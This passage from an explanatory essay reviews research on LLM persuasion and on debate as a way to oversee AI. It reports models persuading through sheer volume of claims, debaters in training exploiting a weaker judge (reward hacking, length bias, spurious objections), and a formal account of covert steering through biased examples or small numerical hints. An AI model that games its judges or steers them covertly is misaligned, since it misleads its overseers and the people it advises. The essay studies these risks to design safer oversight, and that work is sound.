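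On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than it was. They matched it only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. AI systems were also over three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give away part of a £1 bonus.

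Much of the advantage seems to come from making more claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

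Among participants who answered again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The assembly could let the effect fade by waiting several months between hearing the system's case and voting, but members would forget sound arguments too.

Policies have no correct answer, so these experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but not how often it leads them to a wrong answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. An adviser, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, argued for an answer the experimenters had picked at random. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the adviser's answer.

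| Adviser argues for | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Quiz takers with the AI adviser were right 88.6% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54.3% when it argued against it, so their success depended heavily on which side the adviser took. They still resisted bad advice more than half the time, so truth did have an advantage. But some of that advantage must come from people who already knew the answer, and the assembly's members do not know how the draft would turn out.

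The AI's lead over human advisers looks larger for wrong answers partly because human advisers arguing for the truth had already won more than 85% of answers, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the answers that human advisers failed to win, the AI gained 23% when arguing for the truth and 16% when arguing for falsehood, so the results do not suggest that it was especially skilled at lying. Its influence also declined over the quiz, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. People can discover this in a trivia quiz because anyone who knows a few of the answers can notice when the adviser is wrong.

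### Judges who hear both sides

Nobody argued back in these experiments. Supporters of debate reply that persuasion becomes much less dangerous, and may even help, when an opponent can answer. Suppose four of an adviser's 37 claims are false and a member of the assembly has time to check five. If she picks five at random, she has a 54% chance of missing all four false ones. An opponent who knows which claims are false can name one, and she then needs to check only that claim.

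*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments on debate, which had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates about a passage did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used the same kind of hidden text and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But when Kenton and colleagues tested debates without a hidden text that year, judges did not consistently do better than with no help.

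The hidden text matters because it contains the answer, so an honest debater can point to something in it, as Alice pointed to Article 9 of the draft. No such text exists for what happens after sixty years.

It also matters what debate is compared with. Experimenters usually compare it with a single adviser who is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. Debate can beat such an adviser without helping judges much. The assembly needs to know whether its members would do better after a debate than with no advice at all.

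Recent experiments help with this because they record the judges' answers before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues chose ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. The debaters had no secret documents, so the judges were at a disadvantage only because they knew less about the subject.

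| Subject | Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | People | Debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19 | People | One adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Little-known science | People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Little-known science | People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Little-known science | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Little-known science | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

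Debate helped people in both experiments and a single adviser did not, which is evidence for the supporters' view. But the gains are less impressive than they look. On little-known science, the judges began below 50% partly because the researchers had made sure about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate raised them to 58%, 8 points better than guessing. Results varied among models, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

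When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers after the debate and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate didn't help. Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. If this applies to people, the members should vote separately after a debate, and the assembly should not rely on a panel of identical AI judges.

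It is uncertain how well this will hold up against stronger systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight methods. Debate succeeded most often for a given skill gap between the overseer and the system being overseen, but every method did worse as the gap grew.

### Debaters who train to win

The debaters in those experiments followed instructions to argue a side. Training debaters on judges' verdicts could also teach them the judges' weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with mathematics problems. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the effects of training.

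Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge, so the judge's approval rose as accuracy fell. The researchers then added a critic that was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful to the assembly than the higher peak because developers who cannot check answers would not know when to stop training.

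But the critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

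Volume was also the AI systems' main advantage over human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a word limit seems sensible for the assembly's debates. However, a subtle objection to a sixty-year forecast may need more than 150 words. With an opponent, persuasion can therefore help evaluators find the truth, but so far this has worked best when the rules restrict both sides and there is something definite to check.

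An explanation from a single adviser is not enough for evaluators to tell a sound account from a persuasive one. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

### Influence without a false claim

A debater can do harm even if every statement is true and the judge reaches the right verdict. Suppose Alice correctly argues that the country would be richer under the draft. She knows of twenty equally good examples of expiring laws that worked, but uses only the five where the same company supplied the computers. Next month the assembly will choose a supplier for the citizens' panels, and its members now associate that company with success. Bob has no reason to object, because the examples are accurate and the supplier doesn't affect who wins the debate.

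Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe this problem mathematically. Let Φ be a debater's success at the official task, such as winning the debate, and Ψ its success at some hidden aim. The debater chooses a strategy that maximises the expected value of:

Φ + λΨ

Here λ is the weight the debater gives the hidden aim, and the debater considers only strategies whose expected Φ is at least an acceptable level γ. If many strategies win the debate, the debater can choose the one that does most for Ψ. Rewarding correct verdicts does not prevent this, since all these strategies lead to correct verdicts.

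Holland and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a model of debate where Alice reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and Bob can challenge it. The judge can only estimate the right figure, so it has to allow small errors, say up to two percentage points. Alice can then report 51% instead of 50% to hint at one thing, and 49% to hint at another. Each error is too small for Bob to challenge successfully, but they show that the total information Alice passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

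Their partial remedy lets Bob also challenge errors that repeatedly lean in the same direction over many rounds. This constrains Alice more but gives the judge more work. It also applies only to this kind of numerical hint, and would not detect a biased choice of examples. Holland and colleagues prove results about an idealised debate without testing anyone's reactions, so it remains unclear how much a real debater could achieve. The possibility matters more for distant questions, because the members have few impressions of their own and a debater chooses most of the facts they hear.

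### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these studies tests the assembly's whole problem. Carro and colleagues used judges without expertise, but their questions had answers in existing science, and the debaters had not been trained to win. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, but on mathematics and with an AI judge. WhatIfBench has distant questions, but nobody knows the answers. A decisive experiment would combine judges with no experience of the subject, distant questions whose answers the experimenters know but keep hidden, and advisers rewarded for winning.

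The questions could come from simulated countries, like those suggested for testing accuracy, because the researchers would know which of two constitutions did better. They would train the advisers on judges' verdicts until the judges' approval stopped rising. The judges would then read the rules of the simulation and a short history of one country, and say which constitution they expected to do better. The researchers would compare four groups:

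- judges with no adviser;
- judges with one adviser who can choose which side to argue;
- judges with one adviser who has to argue for a side picked at random;
- judges who hear two opposing advisers.

The questions should range from small reforms to complete redesigns. If supporters of debate are right, judges who heard two advisers would stay more accurate than judges with no adviser, even on complete redesigns and after long training. If sceptics are right, that advantage would disappear or reverse.

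Some pairs of constitutions should do equally well, so that the right answer is "no difference". This would show whether judges can resist two advisers who both confidently claim to know the answer. The researchers could also ask the judges about an unrelated matter before and after, to detect the kind of influence that Holland and colleagues describe.

The experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy, researchers need about 390 independent judgements in each group. Testing four groups at each of three distances would therefore take about 4,700 judgements, far fewer than the nearly 19,000 conversations Hackenburg and colleagues analysed. The judgements would have to cover many simulated countries, because a hundred people judging the same country could all make the same mistake.

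The researchers should also record what decided each debate. Judges might do well only when a debater could point to a sentence in the written rules, and that success would not help with disputes like the one about the war.
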